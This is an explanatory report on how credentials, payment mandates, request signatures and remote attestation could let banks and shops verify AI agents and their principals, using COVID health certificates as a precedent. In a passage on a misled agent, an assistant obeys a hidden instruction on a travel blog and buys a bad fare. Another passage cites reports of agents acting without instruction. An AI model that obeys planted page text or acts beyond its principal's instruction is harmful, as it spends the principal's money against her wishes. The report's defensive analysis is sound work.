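# Credentials for autonomous AI agents: what health certificates showed about checking, fraud, access and function creep

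## Agents at the door, and the precedent of health certificates

An AI agent is a program that uses a large AI model to take actions on outside services, such as a bank's website or a shop's checkout, with little or no human approval of each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In 2026 such agents reached millions of consumers, and the services they visit often cannot tell who sent them. One proposed remedy is a credential, a digitally signed statement about an agent or its principal that a service can check before dealing with the agent. Credentials for agents are new and mostly untried, but governments have recent experience with credentials for people. Between 2021 and 2023 they issued billions of COVID-19 health certificates and required them for travel and often for eating in a restaurant.

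Suppose a bank customer asks her agent to move $400 from savings to checking before her rent goes out. The agent logs in to the bank's website with the user name and password she gave it and requests the transfer. The bank receives a correct password and a valid request, but it cannot tell from these whether they came from the customer, her agent or a thief's program. Even if the bank guesses that an agent sent the request, it does not know whether she asked for $400 or the agent misunderstood her.

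Major US banks faced this situation in the autumn of 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, described agents that log in to accounts with the customer's own password and permission, which most banks' rules forbid. One bank executive told her that the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to know whether an agent that had logged in had the customer's authority. Her sources also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without instruction. Those stories come from unnamed people, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Even without such incidents, a bank has the same difficulty identifying who is logging in when a customer shares her password with a well-behaved assistant.

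The largest banks have mostly responded by shutting agents out. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Part of the worry is crime. Hong cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Some smaller banks do give agents access (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*), so what an agent can do for its principal now depends a good deal on where she banks.

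Shops are also split, for reasons that go beyond safety. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, places the block within a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship once agents do the buying. A credential could at least partly address the stated concerns, but a shop that wants people to browse its own pages would still have a commercial motive to turn away an agent with valid credentials.

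### Consumer agents in late 2026

Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, adds that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because purchases exceeded expectations.

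Setting up an agent takes little commitment, and a company presenting its results has an incentive to quote the largest number. According to the internal data behind The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, some weeks after the launch just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, and a little over 4 million used it in some way. If the setup count and the weekly figures date from about the same time, fewer than half of the people who set Muse up used it in a given week. For a bank or a shop, the weekly figure is the better guide to how many agents will turn up, and it is still in the millions for a single product in two countries.

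OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after its user has closed the chat, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Unlike Meta, OpenAI has not published a user count. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that in early December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to subscribers who pay $20, and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Cheaper models made this possible, and there is no sign that their prices have stopped falling.

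### Issuer, holder and verifier

A credential involves three parties. The issuer vouches for a statement by signing it, the holder presents it, and the verifier checks it and decides what to do. With a driving licence, the licensing authority is the issuer, the driver is the holder, and the clerk at the car-hire desk is the verifier. The clerk does not need to know the driver, but she does need to trust the authority and be able to tell a real licence from a fake.

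Paper and plastic credentials meet that second need with watermarks and holograms that a clerk checks by eye. A digital credential uses a digital signature instead. The issuer creates two matching numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a statement, the issuer's software condenses the text into a number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one letter. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce another number, the signature, which it attaches to the statement. Anyone who has the public key can check whether the signature matches the text.

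A toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, shows how anyone can check a signature that only the issuer can make. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If the statement's hash is 4, the issuer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. A verifier raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If a forger changes the statement and its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the secret 7. In this example anyone could work out the 7, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, and the secret can be calculated from those factors. Real RSA keys use a number of more than 600 digits, and the scheme's security depends on how hard that number is to factor.

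The verifier therefore never has to contact the issuer, so the issuer does not learn where the holder has been. The verifier needs a trust list of the issuers it accepts and their public keys. It can then check a statement from a stranger in a fraction of a second, even without a network connection.

A valid signature shows that someone with the issuer's private key signed exactly these words, but the words may still be false. It does not show that whoever presents the credential is its rightful holder, since a credential is a file that anyone can copy. With a health certificate, the person at the door could compare the name and date of birth with an identity card. An agent has no face to compare, but unlike a traveller, it can prove that it holds a private key. The issuer can write the agent's own public key into the credential, and the verifier then asks the agent to sign a fresh random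 number with the matching private key. This test stops a thief who has copied only the credential, but not one who has also copied the private key.

### Who is this, and may it do this?

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do what it is asking to do. An employee's badge may prove who she is without allowing her to open the vault. A cinema usher admits anyone who has a ticket without learning their name.

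Sharing a password with an agent settles both questions at once, but badly. The bank mistakes the agent for the customer and lets it do everything she could do. Meta and Sierra, a customer service company, are developing a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol to separate the two questions. On the protocol's website, they describe access today as all or nothing. Either a company blocks the agent or the agent signs in as the person. Both sides then waste effort as companies try to detect agents and agents try to avoid detection.

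Their example of something in between is a hotel. Any agent may search for rooms without authentication, since for many requests a service has no reason to check who is asking. An agent may see a guest's reservations once the guest has signed in, and may book a room if the guest approves. The agent acts with the guest's full powers only at the far end of the scale. The guest signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses there whether the agent can view the account, make changes, or both, so she doesn't have to give the agent her password.

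Banks have begun to set similar limits. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), outside agents can see customer accounts at several of the largest US banks but cannot move money on their own. JPMorgan told Hong that it turns away agents that use a customer's login but supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through open banking providers, the companies that already connect budgeting apps to bank accounts. The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI models analyse a portfolio and place trades if the user approves each trade, but does not let them make payments or withdraw money.

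Who enforces such a limit matters. A Dot asks its user for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge notes, but OpenAI applies that rule on its own computers, so a bank dealing with the agent cannot see whether anyone approved the action. Scalable Capital applies its limits itself, so they hold whatever the agent does. With a credential that carries the customer's signed consent, the customer would set the limit and the bank could read and enforce it.

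### What health certificates have to do with it

Countries required proof of vaccination for entry long before COVID-19. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations allow a country to require arriving travellers to show that they have had the yellow fever vaccine. Travellers carry a yellow card signed by a clinician and stamped by the vaccination centre. The border officer looks at the stamp but has no practical way to find out whether the centre gave the injection, or whether the centre exists.

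The European Union replaced the stamp with a digital signature. Its Digital COVID Certificate was a QR code, on paper or on a phone, that contained a signed record of a vaccination, a negative test or a recovery. An app could check the signature against the public keys of issuers across the Union. The European Commission proposed the scheme in March 2021, and it applied from 1 July 2021 until 30 June 2023. By 31 October 2022, member states had issued more than 2.2 billion certificates, or about five per inhabitant, because people could get a new one after each dose or test.

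That makes it a useful precedent for agents. The credential was new, and the authorities built the system in months. Issuers of varying competence in many countries had to produce statements that strangers elsewhere would accept, and people with no technical training, such as waiters, carried out millions of checks. Many holders also had a strong reason to cheat, which no pilot project can reproduce. Agents have put institutions under similar time pressure. Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks of its launch, and JPMorgan announced its own policy about three weeks after that. Whatever replaces these blocks will probably be built quickly too.

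The comparison's most serious weakness is that software can be copied and changed in ways a human body can't. A vaccination is a past event in one person's body. Immunity may fade, but the person was still vaccinated and is still the same person. An agent's operator (the company or person that runs it) can copy or change the agent at will. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began to route a Dot's tasks to different underlying models to save computing power, and that it released two further models the same month. The user saw the same Dot, with the same name and the same access to her accounts. A statement about how that Dot behaved in October might have been true when the issuer signed it and wrong by Christmas. Copying causes a separate problem, because a thousand copies of an agent can carry the same credential and private key, and each will pass the test with the random number.

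Agents also differ from travellers in that they act for someone else. A health certificate concerned the person who showed it, but the bank deciding whether to allow the $400 transfer has to consider the customer as well as the agent. It might want proof of three things. The first is identity and authority, meaning that the customer sent the agent and allowed a transfer of this size. The second is provenance, which covers the agent's model, developer, software and operator. The third is a certified property, a tested claim about how the agent behaves, for example that it does not obey instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page. These proofs need different issuers. The customer can sign for her own consent, but she does not know which software OpenAI is running today. OpenAI can describe that software, but it is not the right party to grade the agent's conduct.

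## Identity and authority: who sent the agent and what it may do

Suppose a hotel's website receives a booking from a Muse agent, and the manager asks who made it. Four answers are correct: the copy of the software that was running on one of Meta's computers that afternoon; Muse, a product that millions of people use; Meta, which operates it; and the guest in whose name the agent booked.

Whom or what the manager needs to identify depends on the problem. If the agent sends the same booking forty times in a minute, she needs to identify the running copy so she can block it without turning away every other Muse user. If Muse agents keep misreading the cancellation terms, the fault is in the product, and she needs to contact Meta. If nobody pays the bill, she needs to identify the guest. Health certificates did not raise this problem, because the customer at the restaurant door was the only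 party on the customer's side.

People who write standards for agents combine these meanings in different ways. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, treats an agent as a "workload", meaning a running piece of software. The draft would give each agent exactly one identifier, a kind of web address that begins with the name of the organisation vouching for it. But in current practice, all the copies of a service often share one such identifier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, proposes that the identity also include the agent's model, provider and version.

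### A named principal or a unique person

A bank needs the principal's name or account to know whose money to move. A ticket office that allows four seats per person needs to know that the fifty agents in its queue act for fifty people and not for one tout, but it doesn't need the buyers' names. A name doesn't prove this, since one person can open accounts under several email addresses and pay with several cards.

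Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, would give each person one credential after checking that she exists and does not already have one. She could then prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing who she is, and two websites could not match up her visits. For example, her phone could compute a pseudonym from a secret it holds and the website's name. The ticket office would see the same pseudonym whenever she or her agent came back, so it could count her seats, while any other site would see an unrelated one.

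Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use such credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person. The ticket office would then know that there is a person behind the agent, but not whether that person asked for these seats. A company's purchasing agent, by contrast, has a lawful principal and authority to spend, but there is no single person behind it to count.

### Signing a web request

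An agent reaches a website as a series of web requests. Each request has a method (GET to read a page, POST to submit something), an address, some headers and sometimes a body. Sites have long recognised well-behaved bots by a name in one of the headers or by the network address they come from. Anyone can copy the name, and the network address changes when the operator moves to other computers.

HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard, lets the sender sign a request. The agent's software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, signs them with its private key, and adds the signature and the key's name to the headers. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature against the request it received.

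The agent's software has to choose the right parts of each request to sign. Kasselman and colleagues note that one component in the standard covers only the end of an address, such as "/transfer?amount=400", and leaves out the method and the name of the site. If the agent signs nothing else, someone who intercepts the request can send it to a different site that uses the same path, and the signature will still match. An interceptor could also resend the whole request unchanged, so services add short lifetimes and one-time numbers.

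Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, applies these signatures to agents that browse ordinary websites. The operator publishes its public keys, and its agents sign their requests with the matching private keys. South reports that Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, supports the proposal, as do Cloudflare and Vercel, which serve or protect many websites. He says it is meant to provide a baseline of trust on the public web, separate from permission to use a private account. At the hotel, the manager could learn from such a signature that Meta sent the agent, but nothing about the guest.

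### Delegating access with OAuth

For private accounts, many services already use OAuth, the standard behind the pages where you approve an app's access to your calendar. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI, want to use it for agents rather than invent a replacement. Suppose the bank customer's agent needs to read her balance. The agent sends her to the bank's own sign-in page. She signs in, ideally with a passkey (a private key on her phone that she unlocks with a finger or her face), sees what access the agent is requesting and approves it. The bank then gives the agent a one-time code. The agent returns the code with proof of its own identity and receives an access token, which it attaches to later requests.

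The token identifies the agent and the customer in separate fields. Other fields list the service that should accept the token and the actions it allows. South calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the agent acts as the customer and the bank's logs record only her.

The agent proves its own identity with a credential from the platform that runs it. The platform checks the software and the environment it runs in, then issues a short-lived credential and keeps renewing it, so a thief who copies one has little time to use it. The common alternative is a fixed API key that a programmer pastes into the agent's settings. Kasselman and colleagues call this an "antipattern" because the key works for anyone who has it and doesn't identify who is using it. They also forbid giving the language model any access to the agent's credentials. Ordinary code holds the keys and does the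 signing, so text on a hostile web page cannot make the model reveal them.

Their draft also covers approvals that a service cannot see. A user's click in an OpenAI Dot, for example, does not count as authorisation. The agent has to turn the click into an approval from the service's own authorisation server, for instance by having the bank send a notification to the customer's phone. The draft is informational and currently binds nobody, and it lapses in January 2027 unless its authors renew it.

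### Where the existing protocols fall short

According to South, OAuth works well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present. For example, when an employee's assistant looks things up in the company's customer database, the same company vouches for the employee, the assistant and the database.

It works less well when the agent crosses from one organisation to another. South's example is a financial adviser's agent that collects a client's records from a bank, an investment platform and a credit bureau, none of which manages identities for the others. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a chain of exchanges, in which the agent trades its token at the first organisation for a grant addressed to the second, whose server then issues its own token. This helps if the second organisation already trusts the first. No such trust exists between a family's assistant and an airline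 it has never dealt with, so somebody first has to decide which signers the airline should accept.

Long tasks cause a different problem because a token tied to one login session can expire before the work is done. Setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits, for example, can take weeks. South would give the agent a lasting identity of its own and let it ask the right manager for approval when something unusual comes up, though he concedes that an identity that lasts for weeks is worth stealing. The agent also can't ask about everything. An advertising agent can turn one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, and a person who faces hundreds of prompts stops reading them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares this to a known attack in which thieves send sign-in prompts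 to a victim's phone until she taps "allow".

South also discusses agents that hand parts of their job to sub-agents. The service at the end of the chain is contacted only by the last sub-agent, but it needs to trace the authority back to the user. Each agent in the chain should also pass on less authority than it received. An agent can ask a central server for a narrower token at every step, which takes time but makes the tokens easier to cancel later. It can also use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets a token's holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. These tokens are much harder to cancel because nobody has a list of the copies.

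### A flight for up to $400 by Friday

A mandate avoids repeated prompts by having the user set limits in advance. Suppose a traveller in Chicago tells her assistant on 5 December to book her a flight to Boston for up to $400 by Friday. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a format for such requests. Google introduced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two mandates that divide the traveller's authority. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may spend and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both start "open", with limits but no particular purchase, and the agent "closes" them once it has found a flight.

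The assistant drafts the open mandates but cannot sign them for her. A separate program with no language model, called a trusted surface in AP2, shows her the terms, confirms her identity (by fingerprint, for example) and signs the mandates. Her mandates might contain the following.

| Mandate | Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Airline A, Airline B | Only these may sell the ticket |
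| Checkout | Line items | One of eleven listed fares, quantity 1 | The basket must hold exactly one of them |
| Payment | Amount range | At most 40000, in US cents | Caps the price at $400 |
| Payment | Allowed payees | Airline A, Airline B | Only these may receive the money |
| Payment | Execution date | Not after 11 December 2026 | Sets the last day for payment |
| Payment | Reference | Hash of the open checkout mandate | Stops anyone from using the payment for another errand |
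| Both | Agent's public key | The assistant's key | Only the assistant can close the mandates |
| Both | Expiry | 11 December 2026 | Ends the assistant's authority |

These fields can't hold everything she meant. "By Friday" could mean that she wants to book by Friday or be in Boston by then, and the date field covers only the day of payment. AP2 has no standard field for a route or a departure time, so either the assistant has to search first and list acceptable fares, or airlines have to agree on a new type of limit for flights. AP2 permits new types, but a seller whose software does not recognise one has to treat it as unmet. The amount can also be misread. The field takes cents, yet one example in AP2's documentation writes $100.50 as 100.50. If 400 was meant as dollars, a verifier that read it as cents would refuse any fare above $4.

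By the time she has a ticket, five kinds of signature have accumulated:

1. Her bank has signed a credential that contains the public key of her phone.
2. Her phone has signed the two open mandates, which name the assistant's key.
3. The airline has signed the checkout, here a flight for $312 with its terms.
4. The assistant has signed the closed mandates. These contain a hash of the airline's checkout and a hash that ties each of them to its open mandate.
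5. The airline and its payment processor have signed receipts.

The fourth signature covers the third, so neither side can change the terms afterwards. UCP (2026), the documentation of a shopping protocol that carries AP2 mandates, also requires the shopping platform's signature to cover the seller's.

If the traveller has no credential from her bank, AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows the company that provides the assistant to run the trusted surface and sign the open mandates with its own key. This is simpler, but the proof of her consent is then the company's own statement that she consented. That may satisfy the airline, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute between the traveller and the company.

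The assistant might hand the booking to a sub-agent that specialises in travel. The current version of AP2 does not cover this step, so the details here come from IETF proposals. In one IETF draft, *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), each holder of authority grants a narrower version of it to the next, and the service receives the whole chain. The assistant would sign a new mandate that names the sub-agent's key and allows it to buy only from Airline A, for at most $350, by Thursday. The sub-agent would then close the mandates in the assistant's place. Another IETF draft would let it do so without revealing to Airline A that the traveller would also have accepted Airline B.

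The assistant cannot give a sub-agent more spending authority than it has itself. In AP2's general model, the verifier tests the purchase against every limit in every open mandate in the chain, so the lowest cap applies. If the assistant has a cap of $400 and gives the sub-agent a cap of $350, the sub-agent can spend up to $350. If the assistant had written $500 into the sub-agent's mandate, the sub-agent could still spend only $400.

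When the sub-agent presents the checkout mandates, the airline's software makes these checks:

- It follows the signatures from the sub-agent's key to the assistant's, then to the traveller's, and from hers to an issuer on the airline's trust list.
- It checks that no mandate in the chain has expired, and that the closed one is addressed to this airline and contains a fresh one-time number.
- It computes the hash of the latest checkout it signed and compares it with the hash in the mandate.
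- It confirms that the closed mandate leaves unchanged any value that an open one had fixed.
- It tests the basket against each limit on sellers and items, and refuses if it meets a type of limit it does not know.

The traveller's $400 cap is in the payment mandate, which goes to her credential provider, such as her digital wallet, and sometimes to the card network, but not to the airline. They compare the $312 fare with the mandate's caps before they release a payment token, and the airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Keeping the cap from the airline also protects the traveller, since an airline that knew she would pay $400 would have little reason to offer her a seat for $312.

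### The other payment schemes

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that the FIDO Alliance says was introduced jointly with Google, has much the same structure, with three layers. The user's card provider signs a credential that lasts about a year. The user signs limits for the agent that last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the final purchase and has about five minutes to complete it. If the user approves the exact purchase herself, there is no third layer and her signature lasts about 15 minutes. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that allows the agent to finish. The sample mandates in its documentation last an hour, which would be too short for our traveller.

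Mastercard also says that software can enforce limits on amounts, sellers and payees, while the product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. A user who asks for a blue racket under $300 can rely on the price limit, but no verifier will reject a red racket unless the mandate lists the exact item. Mastercard designed the scheme to work with other protocols and other companies' payment networks.

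Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025 with Cloudflare's help, starts from the agent's requests to a shop instead of the purchase. The agent signs each request using HTTP Message Signatures and marks whether it is browsing or paying. The shop then looks up the agent's key among those of agents that Visa has approved. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer. Because the shop learns that Visa vouches for the agent while it is still browsing, it can let the agent past its bot filters. In the protocol's original form, however, the signature did not include the customer's spending limits. A shop could sensibly use both kinds of scheme, checking a signed request when the agent arrives and a mandate when it pays.

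### A thousand copies with one key

Suppose a thousand copies of the traveller's assistant are running with the same private key, because of theft or the operator's carelessness. Each copy passes all the airline's checks. The mandate still proves that the traveller allowed the holder of this key to buy one flight for up to $400, but the airline cannot tell from it how many holders there are.

AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the seller or wallet rejected its first attempt. This rule restrains an honest agent but does little against copies that have no information about each other. To catch their overlapping purchases, someone who sees all the payments has to count them. AP2 allows the wallet, the network and the payment processor to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. If none of them does, the copies could buy a thousand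 tickets at $312 each, spending $312,000 in total without any single purchase exceeding the limit.

Sub-agents can cause the same problem without any copied keys. If the assistant gives three of them a mandate for $350 each, they can spend $1,050 between them. A wallet that tracks spending has to count it against the traveller's original mandate, not each sub-agent's.

If the platform gives every copy of an agent its own short-lived key, the airline can see from its records which copy did what and block only that one. Kasselman and colleagues suggest, but do not require, storing keys in hardware that makes them harder to steal. Neither measure stops an operator from deliberately sending a thousand agents, each with its own valid key.

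### A user who hands over her password

A customer who gives her agent her bank password bypasses all of this. The password proves only that whoever logged in knew it. If she later disputes a transfer, neither she nor the bank can show whether she made it, her agent made it by mistake, or a thief did. For this reason, NIST objects to sharing passwords in any setting, and it singles out finance and health as fields where people must be able to prove afterwards who did what.

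Companies can solve this for their own staff by giving each agent its own account. NIST considers the problem harder with consumers, because a bank has little or no control over which agent a customer chooses and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance is working on ways to give agents their own means of signing in, tied to the user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

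Request signatures help in part. If an agent logs in with a user's password and signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, the bank knows which company's agent has logged in, but not what the user told the agent to do. An agent can also leave out the signature to pass for the user, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell an agent that works through the screen from the user.

Mandates therefore limit only the agents that use them. As long as a password opens the whole account, an agent that has the password gains nothing by presenting a mandate with a $400 cap. A bank can refuse agents that log in with a password, as JPMorgan does, but then it has to recognise them, and the difficulty of doing so led to the search for credentials. NIST advises making the secure way the easy way as well, because otherwise people will keep handing over their passwords.

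### A valid mandate and a misled agent

Suppose the assistant does the booking itself and reads a travel blog while comparing fares. The blog's owner tells AI agents, in a hidden line on the page, that every flight to Boston has sold out except a nonrefundable one at 5 a.m. for $396. The assistant buys it. The fare is on the traveller's list and below her cap, and every signature is valid.

The credentials still prove that the traveller set these limits, that the assistant kept to them, and that the airline sold this ticket at this price, but not that she would have wanted it. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection (instructions hidden in what an agent reads), and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are there to contain the damage. The traveller paid $84 more than the $312 fare, and even if the ticket is useless to her, she has lost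 less than $400.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of the current version of AP2, Aviv (2026) finds that the weak point comes before anyone signs. Signed mandates protect the details of a purchase, but not the messages from other agents or the results from outside tools that shaped those details. The traveller is particularly exposed while the assistant is drafting her open mandates. If it has already read the hostile page, the list she is about to approve may include the attacker's fare. The trusted surface will show her the list accurately, but she still has to notice one bad choice among eleven, which requires the fare comparison she was using the assistant to avoid.

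*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes tying approval to a single request instead of a range of requests. It separates evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a request satisfies a policy, and evidence of what the agent then did. In the researchers' prototype, the agent proves that a particular request satisfies a policy without revealing the private details behind the proof. This would stop an attacker from reusing an approval for another action. It would not have helped the traveller, because buying the 5 a.m. flight satisfied her policy. The proof also doesn't show that the agent then carries out the approved action, which the researchers describe as an open problem.

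A spending cap works because the traveller can say in advance how much she is willing to lose, which she often can't do for other tasks. The IETF's *ZTIP* (2026), another draft, gives the example of a token issued to let an agent summarise someone's email. If a hidden instruction causes a sub-agent to send all the email to an attacker, the token's signature remains valid, and the service will accept the request if the token's scope includes sending. A token that allowed only reading would block the request. But an agent that has to answer email needs permission to send it, and a spending cap can't limit how much information the agent discloses in a single message.

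## Provenance: what software the agent is running

Suppose the airline discovers that one release of a popular assistant obeys instructions hidden in web pages. It wants to refuse that release until the operator has fixed it, while still selling to everyone else. To do this, it needs evidence of the agent's provenance. It can't use a mandate to tell the faulty release from the repaired one, because both can hold the same key and present the same signatures.

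### Model, software and operator

A travel company that says its agent "runs Llama", an open model from Meta, has named only the model. A model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights, and a hash of those files identifies it exactly. But Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) that every agent built from the same release has the same model hash.

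Ordinary software feeds the model text and carries out its decisions. The agent also has a system prompt (standing instructions written by the operator), a memory, and tools such as a payment account. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) find most of the weaknesses in agent identity in these parts, because an attacker can slip in instructions or steal credentials without touching the model. The operator has to answer for the agent when something goes wrong.

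Each of these can change without the others. The travel company could replace Llama, or keep it and rewrite the prompt. Request signatures such as Web Bot Auth can already identify the operator. The model and the software are harder to establish because often only the operator can see them, and it may have reasons to misreport them.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a way to learn what a distant computer is running without relying on its operator's word. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Phones use such areas to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out. For an agent, the process has five steps:

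1. The operator loads the agent's software into the protected area. As it loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. A checking service sends the machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that the operator cannot read. The chip's manufacturer or the cloud company vouches for that key.
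4. The checking service verifies the signature and compares the measurement with a list of known values for approved releases.
5. The service signs its result, and the airline or bank decides what the agent may do.

With mandates, the airline both checked the credential and decided what to do. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's remote attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, splits these jobs between a "Verifier", which assesses the report, and a "Relying Party", which acts on the result. As the Relying Party, the airline only has to trust the Verifier's signature, rather than keep track of every chip and software release. It still makes its own decision, and might let any agent search for fares but accept refund claims only from approved software.

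The result can reach the airline in two ways. In the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the agent obtains a signed result and shows it to one institution after another, much as a traveller showed a health certificate. In the background-check model, the agent gives its report to the airline, which forwards it to the checking service. The second model makes it easier to keep results up to date, but the airline has to wait for an answer, and the service could learn where the agent has been.

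Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working example on Amazon's cloud. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, behind a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages. When they changed one line of the guardrail's code, the measurement did not match in any of ten trials. They also altered the signed report and the agent's reply 100 times each, and the check detected every change. A report took 0.1 seconds to produce and 0.005 seconds to check. The agent took 25% to 38% longer to write its replies, and the machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, or about $140 a month instead of $8. A bank could easily afford that, but it is a lot for someone who runs an agent at home.

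### Signed build records

A checking service can only compare a measurement with values it already has, and it can't identify software from a hash alone. Somebody has to tell it which value belongs to which release and where that release came from.

Software companies can use signed build records to show how a program was made. A build turns source code into the program that runs, and an attacker who controls this step can add code that isn't in the source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades protection against such tampering. Build level 1 requires the producer to supply a record of how it built the package. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign that record, which exposes changes made after the build. Level 3 also requires the build service to have defences against tampering during the build.

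Many developers sign their releases with Sigstore, which saves them from guarding a private key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the procedure. The publisher signs in through an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher then signs the release, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where anyone can check who signed the release.

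Model developers can now do the same. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any size by hashing their files and signing the hashes. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped to develop it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up the signature check by hand on the servers that download and run the models.

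A build record would not have warned the airline about the faulty assistant, because the developer did build that release and its record would be valid. Once somebody has found the fault, the record lets the checking service tell the faulty release from the repaired one.

### When the model runs on someone else's computer

An agent that uses a hosted model exchanges text with another company's computers, so it can't measure the model itself. Jin and colleagues built an agent that used GPT-5.1 this way. The measured code fixed which service the agent called and could also have confirmed that the genuine service answered, but it could not establish which model produced the answer. The researchers let whoever checks the report decide whether to trust the outside service. An OpenAI Dot's tasks go to different models at different times, so the airline would have to trust OpenAI's statement of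 which model handled each task.

The host could attest its own machines and pass the reports along. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that does this for the model, any fine-tuning add-ons, the agent's code and the user's input on each run. Without such reports, an outsider has to infer which model is running from its answers.

Some hosts seem to serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 access points from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence, but not proof, of which model is running.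 Their results are also weak evidence about companies that host their own models.

Better statistical tests help detect a host that swaps the model only some of the time. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) kept false alarms within its preset limit on 26 honest services, and it detected a host that substituted another model in 10% of its replies. It needed a few hundred requests, which cost cents. An airline is unlikely to test every visiting agent that thoroughly, but an issuer could do so once before it signs a credential.

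In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an issuer checks which model an agent uses. Each agent first gets an identifier on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and then applies for credentials. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In this scheme, only someone with a secret can produce the watermark, but anyone can detect it. If the issuer finds it, it accepts the agent's claim and can sign a credential that names the model.

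The researchers' experiments measured cost and speed:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering an agent, over 100 rounds | 15.37 seconds and an estimated $0.88 each |
| Checking identity | About 6.5 seconds |
| Small task to show that the agent is working | About as long as the identity check |
| Comparing the two agents' records of their conversation | Under 1 second |
| Whole check, with 1 to 50 pairs of agents at once | About 13.5 seconds |
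| Completed checks per second | 0.07 with one pair, 3.25 with fifty |

The time per check hardly grew with the number of agents, so the design can probably handle many more than fifty pairs. A 13.5-second wait is bearable before a flight booking but not before every page load. Xu and colleagues report no results for the watermark test, so their work doesn't show how often it would accept the wrong model or reject the right one.

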